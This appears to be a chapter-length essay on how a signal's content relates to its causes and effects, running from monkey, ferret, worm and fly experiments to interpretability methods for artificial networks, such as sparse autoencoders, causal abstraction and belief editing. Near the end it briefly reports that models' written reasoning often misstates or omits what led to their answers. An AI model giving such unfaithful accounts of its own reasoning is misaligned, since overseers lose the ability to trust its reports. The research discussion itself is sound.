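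A signal can correlate closely with a decision without helping to cause it. The decision might be made elsewhere and then influence LIP. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* similarly concludes that, for cells in other areas involved in perceiving self-motion, correlations with choices may come from signals sent back by later stages of processing. If that is also true of LIP, "I have chosen the left target" would describe its activity better than "the dots seem to be moving left".

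But a missing effect is ambiguous. In the earlier example, the insect had a spare cell, A*, with the same connections as cell A. Silencing A would change nothing as long as A* still worked, even though A has a complete path from sugar to feeding. Katz and colleagues looked for signs that something had taken over from LIP. They found no change in performance during or between sessions. They also found no clear effect when they placed both targets on the side served by the silenced area, which should have made it harder for the other half of the brain to compensate.

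Danique Jeurissen, Michael Shadlen and colleagues (2022) got a different result in *Deficits in Decision-Making Induced by Parietal Cortex Inactivation Are Compensated at Two Timescales*. When they silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, the monkeys' decisions became clearly biased. The bias faded while the area was still silent, quickly within a session and more slowly from one session to the next. This suggests that other areas took over, and that averaging the effect over many sessions might hide LIP's contribution. In an earlier experiment, applying current to LIP changed both what monkeys decided and how long they took, which also suggests that the area contributes. Katz and colleagues reply that the current could have spread to connected areas.

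LIP probably contributes to these decisions in an intact brain but is not essential. The effect condition concerns what a signal normally does, so a signal can have content even if the brain can manage without it. The effects of silencing an area may reflect how the rest of the brain adapts as much as what the area was doing. To separate the two, researchers need to measure the effect immediately, before other areas can adjust.

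### Giving an area a different input

Stimulating or silencing a group of cells changes its activity for a few seconds or hours. Researchers can also give an area a new source of signals and let the animal get used to it. Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013), in *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, fitted adult rats with an infrared sensor on the head and connected it to electrodes in their touch cortex. Rats can't see infrared light, but these learned to use the signals to tell infrared sources apart, and explored their surroundings to do so.

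According to Thomson, the rats at first scratched their faces when the signals came, as though something had touched them. Over about a month they learned to go to the light instead. The cause of the pulses stayed the same throughout, but their effect changed. On a theory based only on information, the pulses carried information about infrared light from the first day. On Dennett's account, they carried a false message, something like "touch on the face", until the rats learned to respond in a way that suited a light.

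Even then, the signal may have kept its old content. A person whose phone vibrates in a pocket feels a vibration and infers that someone is calling. The rats might likewise have felt a touch and learned that it meant a light. Their cells still responded when something moved their whiskers, so the signal still had its old use. An experimenter would need a task in which the rats treated touches and lights differently to decide between "light over there" and "a touch, which means a light".

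Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur (2000) used such a task in *Visual Behaviour Mediated by Retinal Projections Directed to the Auditory Pathway*. They operated on newborn ferrets so that, on one side of the brain, fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally receives signals from the ear. This part then passed visual signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, cells in that cortex responded to light and formed a map of the visual field.

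The researchers taught the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light. During training, they showed the light only in the half of the visual field that the normal side of the brain handles. When they then showed it in the other half, so that the signals reached the rewired side, the ferrets went to the light spout. The ferrets still did so after the researchers destroyed the visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side, which left the auditory cortex as the main route for the signals. When the researchers then destroyed the auditory cortex too, the ferrets no longer responded to lights in that half.

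This is strong evidence that a signal's place in the brain does not fix its content. Impulses in auditory cortex led the ferrets to give the response for light, though they had never been rewarded for responding to those impulses that way. With only two spouts, the ferrets might have been treating the light merely as something that was not a sound. But they could also use the rewired pathway to distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision, so the pathway gave them some detail about what was in front of them. Their choice of spout doesn't show what the light looked like to them, if it looked like anything.

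The experiment is less helpful in deciding what does fix content. The surgery changed only where the signals came from, but their effects also became appropriate to light, probably because the ferrets grew up moving around in a lit world with the new connections. A philosopher who thinks that causes alone determine content would have predicted the same result as Dennett. A philosopher who thinks that the internal structure of the activity determines content might have predicted it too, because the rewired cortex also developed groups of cells tuned to the orientation of lines, much like those in visual cortex. To test the effect condition by itself, an experimenter would have to change only where an area's signals go, leaving its inputs and internal structure alone, and this requires knowing every route the signals take out of the area.

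## Following every path through a small nervous system

Nobody knows every route out of a ferret's auditory cortex, but researchers have mapped nearly all the neurons and connections of a few much smaller animals. To make such a map, called a connectome, anatomists cut a nervous system into thousands of very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and reconstruct the cells from the images. The connectome lists which cells connect to which, and by how many synapses. If a signal's content depends on its routes to the senses and muscles, this list should help a great deal in working out what the signal is about.

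The most mature connectome is that of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* explains that the neurons are the same from worm to worm and their connections are largely the same. A physiologist can therefore find a given cell in any worm and build on what others have learned about it.

A wiring diagram omits much of what determines a cell's effects. The number of synapses only roughly indicates a connection's strength, and the images used to make the diagram may not show whether the connection excites or inhibits. One worm neuron, AFD, has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. Neurons can also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with.

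The diagram does not show the animal's current state either. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022), in *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, studied a fruit-fly neuron called Clavicle, which receives signals directly from taste cells. In hungry flies it responded to sugar but not to water. In flies the researchers had put into a thirst-like state, it responded to both. "Sugar" would be a reasonable label for Clavicle's signal in the first state but too narrow in the second, and an observer with only the wiring diagram would not know which state the fly was in.

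A connectome also does not record why its connections survived, so it cannot show whether a movement benefits the animal or is a harmless by-product, like the wagging of a happy dog's tail.

### What happens when one worm neuron fires

Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured the effects of the worm's neurons directly by activating them one at a time and watching the others (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They bred worms whose neurons contained two added proteins. One activated a neuron when light of a certain colour hit it, and the other glowed more brightly when the neuron was active. Every 30 seconds, the researchers aimed a pulse of light at a single neuron in the head of a worm held still. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

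In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The test was strict, and many of the other pairs remained undecided, but the result still shows that an observer can learn little from the mere existence of a path. *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, notes that no neuron is more than four connections from any other. Almost every neuron therefore has a route to almost every other, but most of these routes carried no signal that the researchers could reliably detect. Even among directly connected pairs, a large fraction passed a separate test for having no effect.

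A direct connection is only one of the paths between two cells, so Randi and colleagues also simulated the whole network. They took the strengths of the connections from the wiring diagram and estimated from gene activity which ones were inhibitory. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but over all pairs the simulation was less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair (its R² was below zero). The researchers then adjusted the strengths and signs to best fit the measurements, without adding any new connections. The fit improved but remained poor.

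Some of the missing links turned out to be chemical signals outside the synapses. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, all of them weak. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but in the living worm they responded strongly. In mutant worms that cannot release peptides in the usual way, the responses were weaker or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only by such signals, and think there are probably more. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) separately mapped the worm's peptide signalling in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*.

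Such measurements can change how an observer labels a cell. Earlier work suggested that the neuron AVJ helps the worm move forward after laying eggs. Randi and colleagues found that activating AVJ also activates AVD, a neuron whose activity accompanies backward movement when something disturbs the worm. If this happens in normal life, "go forward" is at best an incomplete description of what AVJ's signal does. The atlas alone is not enough to tell whether it happens, because the researchers held the worms still.

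The atlas also has limits. The worms belonged to an engineered strain that moves much more slowly than normal worms. The same stimulation sometimes had different effects, even exciting a cell on one trial and inhibiting it on another. And because the researchers activated one neuron at a time, a cell that fires only when two inputs arrive together would have seemed unresponsive to either. The simulation's other assumptions, such as those about timing, may also partly explain the poor fit. But the evidence that RID strongly affects cells it hardly connects with does not depend on any simulation.

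### From sugar to feeding in the fruit fly

Predictions from wiring have done much better in the fruit fly. The diagram of the fly's brain completed in 2024 contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a simulation. Each simulated cell works like Dennett's simplified neuron, except that an impulse counts for more if it arrives through more synapses, and its effect fades with time. The researchers predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and used this to set whether it excited or inhibited others. They did not train the simulation to do anything.

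Activating the taste cells that respond to sugar caused activity to spread through the simulated brain to motor neuron 9, which lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. This happened in every run at a moderate level of stimulation. With the connection strengths shuffled at random, it happened in one run out of 100.

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the simulation's predictions on living flies, and 91 per cent were correct. That figure can mislead, because most of the tests came from a single screen of 106 cell types. The simulation predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. Since only 14 types had any effect, guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for about 87 per cent of them all. Finding 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm is therefore more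 impressive than the overall percentage. Outside the screen, 84 per cent of the predictions were correct.

Ir94e cells are taste cells that respond to low concentrations of salt, among other things, and earlier work suggested that they attract flies to it. In the simulation, however, they made motor neuron 9 less active. When the researchers activated these cells in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar water, but strong sugar water overcame the effect. The simulation had predicted both results. The description "attractive taste" therefore no longer fitted what the cells do, even though they still respond to the same things.

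The failures came from features that the simulation lacked. Activating Phantom neurons makes a real fly extend its proboscis but didn't do so in the simulation. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that promotes feeding, so activating Phantom may work by releasing the third from inhibition. But the simulated cells are silent until something excites them, so there was no inhibition to remove. Another neuron, Usnea, probably depends on peptides, which the simulation also omitted.

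The fly and worm results are compatible because the tests were different. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons all over the head. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested yes-or-no predictions about a fairly short pathway, and they already knew which cells taste sugar and which motor neuron lifts the proboscis. Wiring seems to be a good guide to the main effects of a well-connected pathway whose two ends are already identified, but it is a much poorer guide to everything a cell does.

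Even in this pathway, labels taken from the senses soon become inaccurate. Walker, Peña-Garcia and Devineni (2025) found in *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* that the first cells to receive signals from the taste cells mostly process one taste each, but that the next cells overlap more in the tastes they process. In the simulation, sugar activated 377 neurons and water activated 391, with 250 neurons activated by both. Only two neurons responded to both sugar and bitter substances. For a neuron that responds to sugar and water and promotes feeding, "something worth swallowing" is a better label than "sugar".

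### How strongly one cell influences another

The 2024 diagram stops at the neck, so it does not show how signals reach the legs or wings. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain of one female fly together with the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The two contain about 160,000 neurons, and 155 people spent three and a half years correcting the computer's reconstruction. The map is still incomplete, since the team could match both sides of a synapse to identified cells in only 18 per cent of those detected, but the connections between known cell types agreed well with earlier maps.

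Bates and colleagues devised a measure of how strongly any neuron is placed to influence any other by all the routes between them. Suppose a sugar-sensing cell S connects to two central cells, A and C. A also connects to C, and C connects to a motor neuron, M. The weight of each connection is its share of the receiving cell's input synapses:

| Connection | Synapses | Receiving cell's total | Weight |
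|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 40 | 100 | 0.4 |
| S to C | 30 | 100 | 0.3 |
| A to C | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| C to M | 20 | 200 | 0.1 |

When S is held at an activity of 1, C receives 0.3 directly and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through A, so the influence of S on C is 0.5. The influence of C on M is 0.1, so the influence of S on M is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

Loops add further terms. If 20 of A's other input synapses come from C, then a tenth of C's activity (0.2 × 0.5) returns to it after each trip round the loop. The influence of S on C becomes 0.5 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …), or about 0.56. For a whole nervous system, the calculation is:

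r = s + Ws + W²s + W³s + …

The vector s marks which cells are stimulated, W contains all the weights, and r is the resulting activity of every cell. Ws is the activity that arrives over one connection, W²s the activity that arrives over two, and so on. The infinite sum equals (I − W)⁻¹s, where I is the identity matrix, so a computer can add up all the routes without listing them. Bates and colleagues ignore connections of fewer than five synapses and rescale the weights so that activity in loops dies away. Finally, they take the logarithm of each influence and add 24 to avoid negative scores. With natural logarithms, an influence of 0.5 becomes 23.3 and one of 0.1 becomes 21.7.

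They calculated about 24 billion such scores, one for each pair of neurons in each direction. This largely solves the practical problem of billions of routes passing through a single cell. They also found that routes in the fly are short. The neurons that run between the brain and the nerve cord are typically three connections from a given sensory neuron, and never more than six.

But the scores are unsigned, so inhibition counts the same as excitation. If C inhibited M instead of exciting it, its influence would still be 0.1. A cell that starts a meal and a cell that stops one could therefore have identical scores for both their causes and their effects. The calculation also has no thresholds, so it cannot represent a cell that fires only for a combination of inputs. Bates and colleagues write that the scores are "no substitute for experiments".

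One of their own results illustrates the danger. They sorted the neurons running between the brain and the nerve cord into groups with similar connections, and named each group after a likely function, such as walking or feeding. The procedure put the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, in a group concerned with taste and touch. The team moved it and two related types to the threat-response group by hand, because experiments had already shown what they do. They suspect that the cells' unusual size and shape caused errors in detecting their synapses. Experiments had revealed the functions of only about 9 per cent of the neurons in these groups, so a similar mistake about one of the others might go unnoticed.

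### Running the whole diagram

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, combined the two approaches. They simulated the new diagram using the settings that Shiu and colleagues had published. They wrote down what would count as success, then tested 15 pathways with known functions, of which seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of the receiving cell's input synapses.

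An observer who used this threshold to decide which routes to ignore would miss one of the best-known routes in the fly. The giant fibre supplies only 0.5 per cent of the synapses on the motor neuron for the jump, and in the simulation it failed to make that neuron fire. In a real fly, the two cells also have a direct electrical connection, which the diagram does not include. The pathway worked once the researchers added this connection by hand.

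Another of the neurons they tested, DNa02, exists once on each side of the brain. In a living fly, activating the left one turns the fly left. In the simulation, it increased the activity of the left legs' motor neurons, which would turn a simulated body right. When the researchers kept the wiring the same but gave every neuron a little random background activity, the left DNa02 instead reduced activity on its own side, as expected from its effect in the living fly, though the reduction fell just short of their threshold. An observer who relied on the simulation without background activity would have labelled the signal "turn right" when it means "turn left".

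In the simulated body, the network guided the fly to 95 per cent of odour sources, compared with 18 per cent for a randomly rewired network, so the wiring matters for behaviour. But Minnick and colleagues wrote the rules that converted neural activity into steps and turns. Because the rule for turning directly used the output of certain central neurons, they had supplied part of the link between those neurons and the fly's movements.

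Other researchers look for the smallest part of a diagram that can still produce a behaviour in simulation. *ApproxBrain* (2026) warns that finding such a circuit does not show that a real animal needs it, or that no other circuit could produce the same behaviour.

### A cell that might mean "this smell is safe"

Bates and colleagues use their diagram to suggest a function for MBON20, a neuron that carries signals out of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. MBON20 is a good example of a central cell because smell signals from the antennae pass through at least two other sets of neurons before they reach it, and its own signals must pass through others to reach the leg muscles.

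The routes into and out of MBON20 suggest what its signal is about. Upstream, pain-sensing neurons in the legs connect to neurons that release dopamine in the mushroom body. When a smell accompanies pain, the dopamine should weaken the connections by which that smell excites MBON20. Smells that have not been paired with pain should continue to excite it. Downstream, MBON20 appears to inhibit DNp42, a neuron that makes the fly walk backwards from something harmful. The signal therefore seems to occur when a smell has not been followed by pain, and to stop the fly from retreating.

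Bates and colleagues describe the smells that excite MBON20 both as lacking negative associations and as "associated with safety". These are different. A smell that the fly has never met has no negative associations, but the fly has not learned that it is safe either. A third possibility is that the signal means something good is nearby. An experimenter could record from MBON20 while presenting four smells with different histories:

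| Possible label | New smell | Smell met only in safe periods | Smell paired with sugar | Smell paired with pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No known harm from this smell" | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| "This smell is safe" | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| "Something good is here" | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |

The known routes support the first label because they allow pain to weaken a response but don't allow safety to strengthen one. The recording might reveal a route that is missing from the diagram.

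The experimenter would also have to test MBON20's effects, because its inhibition of DNp42 is inferred from the diagram, and such inferences can be wrong. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, for example, a large neuron in the mushroom body excited its targets instead of inhibiting them, as it does in a real fly, because the computer had misidentified its transmitter. If MBON20 excited DNp42, its causes would suggest a harmless smell but its effects would suggest a harmful one, and none of the three labels would fit. Activating MBON20 with light while recording from DNp42 would show whether it excites or inhibits DNp42.

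Another test would be to silence MBON20 briefly, before other cells could compensate, while the fly encountered a harmless smell together with a mild threat. If the fly then backed away more often than usual, but only when the smell was present, that would be good evidence that its brain uses the signal as information about the smell. We could still describe the same signal by its effect, as "don't back away", unless MBON20 also promotes something else, such as feeding. The influence scores would help us check for other effects, because they show which neurons MBON20 is best placed to affect, and so where to record next.

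## Artificial networks, where every cause and effect can be measured

An experimenter can do to an artificial neural network everything that a physiologist would like to do to MBON20. The computer that runs the network stores the strength of every connection and can record the activity of every unit. It can repeat a run exactly, or repeat it with one state replaced. The network has no unmapped peptides, and its other parts don't adapt when the experimenter silences one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine having such access to a brain and ask what work would remain before anyone could explain thought and behaviour. Judging by artificial networks, explaining them would still take a good deal of work.

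These networks consist of layers of units. Like Dennett's simplified neuron, each unit adds up its inputs from the previous layer, but every connection has its own strength, or weight. The unit then applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero, and the result is its activation. A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. Its first layer receives the text, and its last layer scores every possible next token, which may be a word or part of a word. Anyone can read the text at both ends, but the units in the middle layers aren't labeled with what they represent.

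Researchers call what they try to label in those layers "features". A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so a feature is usually a direction in the layer's state space, which amounts to a weighted sum of many activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also use "feature" for what such a direction is about, which confuses vehicle with content. Here "feature" always means the vehicle.

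Researchers can find features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses an autoencoder for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that has 34 million features, about 100 of them active at a time. One feature became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture showed it. When researchers amplified this feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The feature's causes and effects both suggest the label "Golden Gate Bridge", although other bridges could activate it too.

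### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Most feature labels are based only on the feature's causes. The usual procedure finds the passages that activate a feature most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared this procedure with two based on effects.

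The first procedure multiplies the feature's direction by the table of numbers that turns the model's final activations into scores for words. Suppose the direction is (2, −1) and the table's entries for "war", "bird" and "peace" are (3, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 2). Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are 5, −1 and −4, so the feature promotes "war" and suppresses "peace". This calculation is quick but ignores the layers between the feature and the output. The second procedure holds the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and records which words' scores change most, so it includes the effects of the later layers.

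The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two other features chosen at random. A second language model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so it would be right a third of the time by guessing.

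Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested about 12,000 features from four models. Descriptions based on inputs generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining them usually gave the best results on both. Even the best combinations passed the output test only about 66 per cent of the time for features in the main stream of activations that runs through the layers, and 45 to 50 per cent of the time for features in the processing blocks that add to this stream.

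The researchers then compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features, and the output-based one covered a broader topic for 23. For another 23, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and for the last 13 they had no clear relation. One feature whose descriptions made sense together became active in passages about business competition and promoted words about war. It seems to help the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would suggest by itself.

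This comparison probably understates the disagreement, because it included only descriptions that had passed both tests. The tests are also lenient. "Food" would pass the input test for a feature that responds only to steak if sentences about food activated the feature more than other sentences did. Holding a feature at a high value throughout a text may produce effects it never has in ordinary use, whereas Dennett's effect condition concerns what a state normally does.

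The results show that a label based on causes can omit much of what a feature does, but they don't show that effects help determine the feature's content. A philosopher who thinks causes are enough could say that the output test measures what the model does with content it already has. Chalmers reports that theories of content increasingly appeal to both causes and effects. Causes seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Effects work better for abstract concepts but often leave the content indeterminate.

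Some features had known effects but no known cause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 "dead" features, which no passage in a large collection of text had activated. They used the words that each feature promoted or suppressed to write new inputs. These inputs activated 62 per cent of the features in the main stream and 9 per cent of those in the processing blocks. So a feature's effects can help researchers find its causes. But most of the successful inputs contained only one word or part of a word, so they are little evidence of what a feature is about.

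### Swapping a state between two runs

A label for one feature does not explain how that feature works with the others. Geiger and colleagues start with a hypothesis about the whole procedure and ask whether the network carries it out. In their main example, someone sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to say whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither.

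A simple model of the task has three steps. B1 is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and B2 is defined the same way for the faces. The answer is "yes" if B1 equals B2. The question is whether anything in a network has the same role as B2.

Geiger and colleagues build a small network with four inputs, two middle layers of four units each, and one output. Suppose each input is 1 or 0, standing for a diamond or a circle in the first two and a smile or a frown in the last two. In the first middle layer, H1 is active if the first shape's number is larger than the second's, and H2 if it is smaller. H3 and H4 compare the faces in the same way. If a pair matches, both of its units are 0. The rest of the network computes:

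output = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

Here d₁ is H1 + H2 and d₂ is H3 + H4. An output of 0 means "yes" and anything higher means "no".

To test whether H3 and H4 together play the part of B2, an experimenter runs the network on one input, records these two units, and inserts their values while the network processes another input. This is an interchange intervention:

| Run | Shapes | Faces | H1, H2 | H3, H4 | Output | Answer |
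|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Diamond, circle | Frown, frown | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Second | Diamond, diamond | Smile, frown | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| First, with H3 and H4 from the second | Diamond, circle | Frown, frown | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |

In the simple model, the same swap combines B1 = 0 from the first run with B2 = 0 from the second. The two are equal, so the model predicts "yes", which matches the network's answer. Both original runs gave "no", so the swap could not have produced "yes" just by copying an answer from one run to the other. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of runs, and the network's answer matches the simple model's prediction for all of them.

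Causal abstraction generalises this test. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening in the network and then translating the result into the model's terms always gives the same result as making the corresponding intervention in the model:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the simple model, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the model, and τ translates the network's states into the model's.

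Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When researchers trained a network on the same kind of task, no group of units matched B1 or B2, but some directions in state space did. Suppose, for example, that one unit's activation is p + q and another's is p − q. Replacing either activation alters both p and q, but changing their sum while keeping their difference fixed alters only p. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow the state space to be transformed, in this case by a rotation, before they look for the simple model's variables.

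### Deriving content from causal role

Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs already represent shapes and faces and that the output already represents "yes" or "no". They then apply three criteria to the states in between: a state must carry information about some condition, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the condition. B2 meets all three, because it varies with whether the faces match, the answer depends on it, and if an experimenter sets it to 0 when both faces are smiling, B2 misrepresents them and the answer is wrong. H3 and H4 inherit the content "the faces match" or "the faces differ" because they have the same role as B2.

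This is close to Dennett's account, and the paper quotes his remark that a vehicle's content "is and must be a function of its function in the system". The state also meets the most demanding of the three senses of representation that Baker and colleagues distinguish, since the network uses it. But its content depends on the periphery. If the last two inputs stood for arrows instead of faces, H3 and H4 would be about arrows, although nothing inside the network would have changed.

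Errors are harder to account for. Suppose a trained network fits the simple model except that one pair of different faces puts it into the state for matching faces, and it gives the wrong answer. A more complicated model with this exception built into B2 fits the network perfectly, and under that model B2 was right, which makes it hard to say that the network misrepresented those faces. Dretske's early theory made false information impossible in much the same way, by widening the content to cover every cause.

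Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler model may still explain more, for example if it predicts new cases better or if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it. Both suggestions are sensible, but they depend on more than what the network currently does with the inputs under study.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

An interchange test can show that a simple model fits, but not that it is the only model that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two middle layers of three units each to compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A procedure could compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", with different intermediate steps.

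The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could perform the whole task when run alone. They found 85, and the units in each could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in an average of 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They then searched the intact network for places where the steps of two candidate procedures might occur. Both procedures fitted, and a total of 159 ways of locating their steps passed every interchange test.

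As the networks' middle layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent did by the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Dennett's crossword argument relies on constraints to rule out rival interpretations, and these experiments suggest that a network's size can make those constraints less effective.

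Some of the rival explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. If its activity has to be divided into "off" and "on", a line between 0 and 1 makes "on" mean "at least one input is on", and a line between 1 and 2 makes it mean "both are on". The unit's activation is a count of its active inputs, and the explanations disagree because they reduce that count to a yes-or-no label. Also, a part that can do the job alone may not be the part the intact network relies on.

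This doesn't rule out the 159 mappings, because they passed causal tests in the intact network. Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, since different divisions suit different purposes. That is a good reply when two researchers have different purposes, but Méloux and colleagues held the purpose fixed and still found incompatible explanations. They suggest either accepting any explanation that gives good predictions and control, or adopting stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

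### A mapping that does all the work

The problem is worse if any translation of the state space is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any procedure for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions, at least for interventions that use values produced by actual inputs:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as pieces of text do.
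2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that would lead to it.
4. The network has room for the procedure's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces a different state, the state identifies the input. A complicated enough mapping can then act like an enormous lookup table, pairing each state with whatever value the procedure would have at that step, and each intervention with a replacement state that leads to the required output.

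Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, including for networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised procedure includes an inner step that registers the order of the names. Flexible mappings passed almost every interchange test, even in language models with untrained, random weights. Since these models had learned nothing, the procedure must have come from the mappings.

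Two further results suggest how to tell a real procedure from one that the mapping has supplied. The mappings failed when trained on one set of names and tested on another. With only linear mappings, which can rotate the state space but not bend it, success in the interchange tests increased roughly with the model's ability to do the task.

One reply to the theorem is therefore to allow only linear mappings. This restriction is principled because a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, as a linear decoder does. But a linear mapping would miss how some small networks mentioned by Geiger and colleagues store a sequence of symbols. These networks use size as well as direction, and a symbol's position determines the order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large language model, but Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide case by case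 which mappings to allow.

Geiger and colleagues reply differently. They accept that a network implements every procedure that some mapping fits, because each mapping would let an experimenter control the network as the procedure predicts, but they deny that every such procedure explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. If a child uses the simple model's procedure to solve the problem with shapes and faces, the child should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows, provided they can tell up from down. In language models, locating a procedure's variables has helped researchers predict whether a model will succeed on variants of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

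This second reply is stronger because it tests the mapping on cases that did not shape it. But it also implies that even a complete record of a network's causes and effects, from input to output, does not determine what a middle state is about without some way to decide which patterns count as states. An interpreter has to decide that from how the network generalizes to new cases, or from how it learned.

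### Reading beliefs and goals

A list of active features, even correctly labelled, would not show what a model believes or wants. Chalmers notes that if features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The same proposition can also be the content of a belief or a goal. A model that represents a group of people as often being refused loans may believe that this happens or have it as a goal. Chalmers calls the attempt to identify such attitudes propositional interpretability.

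Beliefs and goals differ in causal role, as one of Chalmers's examples shows. A thermostat in a room at 60 degrees may have a setting of 70. If its two registers use the same code, a pattern meaning 70 could occur in either. In one register it follows the temperature of the room, and in the other it makes the heating change that temperature. (Chalmers doesn't claim that thermostats have minds, and offers a broader notion of attitude that avoids the question.)

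The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Researchers would have to list only the active or most important attitudes.

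The most convincing example so far comes from a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained decoders to tell from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. They then changed the activations from the pattern for black to the pattern for white, and the network chose moves that suited a board with a white piece on that square. The activation pattern therefore meets both the source condition and the effect condition.

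Attempts to edit a belief have had mixed results. In one experiment, researchers found activations in a language model that were important for placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and adjusted the layer containing them so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But given the opening "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The model lacked some of the responses that should come with the belief, like Dennett's Tom, who mentions a brother in Cleveland but can't name him.

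Goals are harder to decode than beliefs about a board. Researchers can train a decoder for a proposition only if they know when the proposition is true. In Othello they can check the board, but they have no comparable record of a model's goals. A pure language model also raises a difficulty about the periphery, because it has only words as inputs and outputs. Chalmers leaves open whether its attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. For example, the feature that links business to "war" might concern only which phrases are common.

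### Turning activations into words

Decoders of this kind can detect only what researchers thought to look for. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but Chalmers warns that this text often misstates or omits what led to the answer. A newer approach is to train a language model to describe activations. In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported "activation oracles", language models trained to answer plain-language questions about their own activations.

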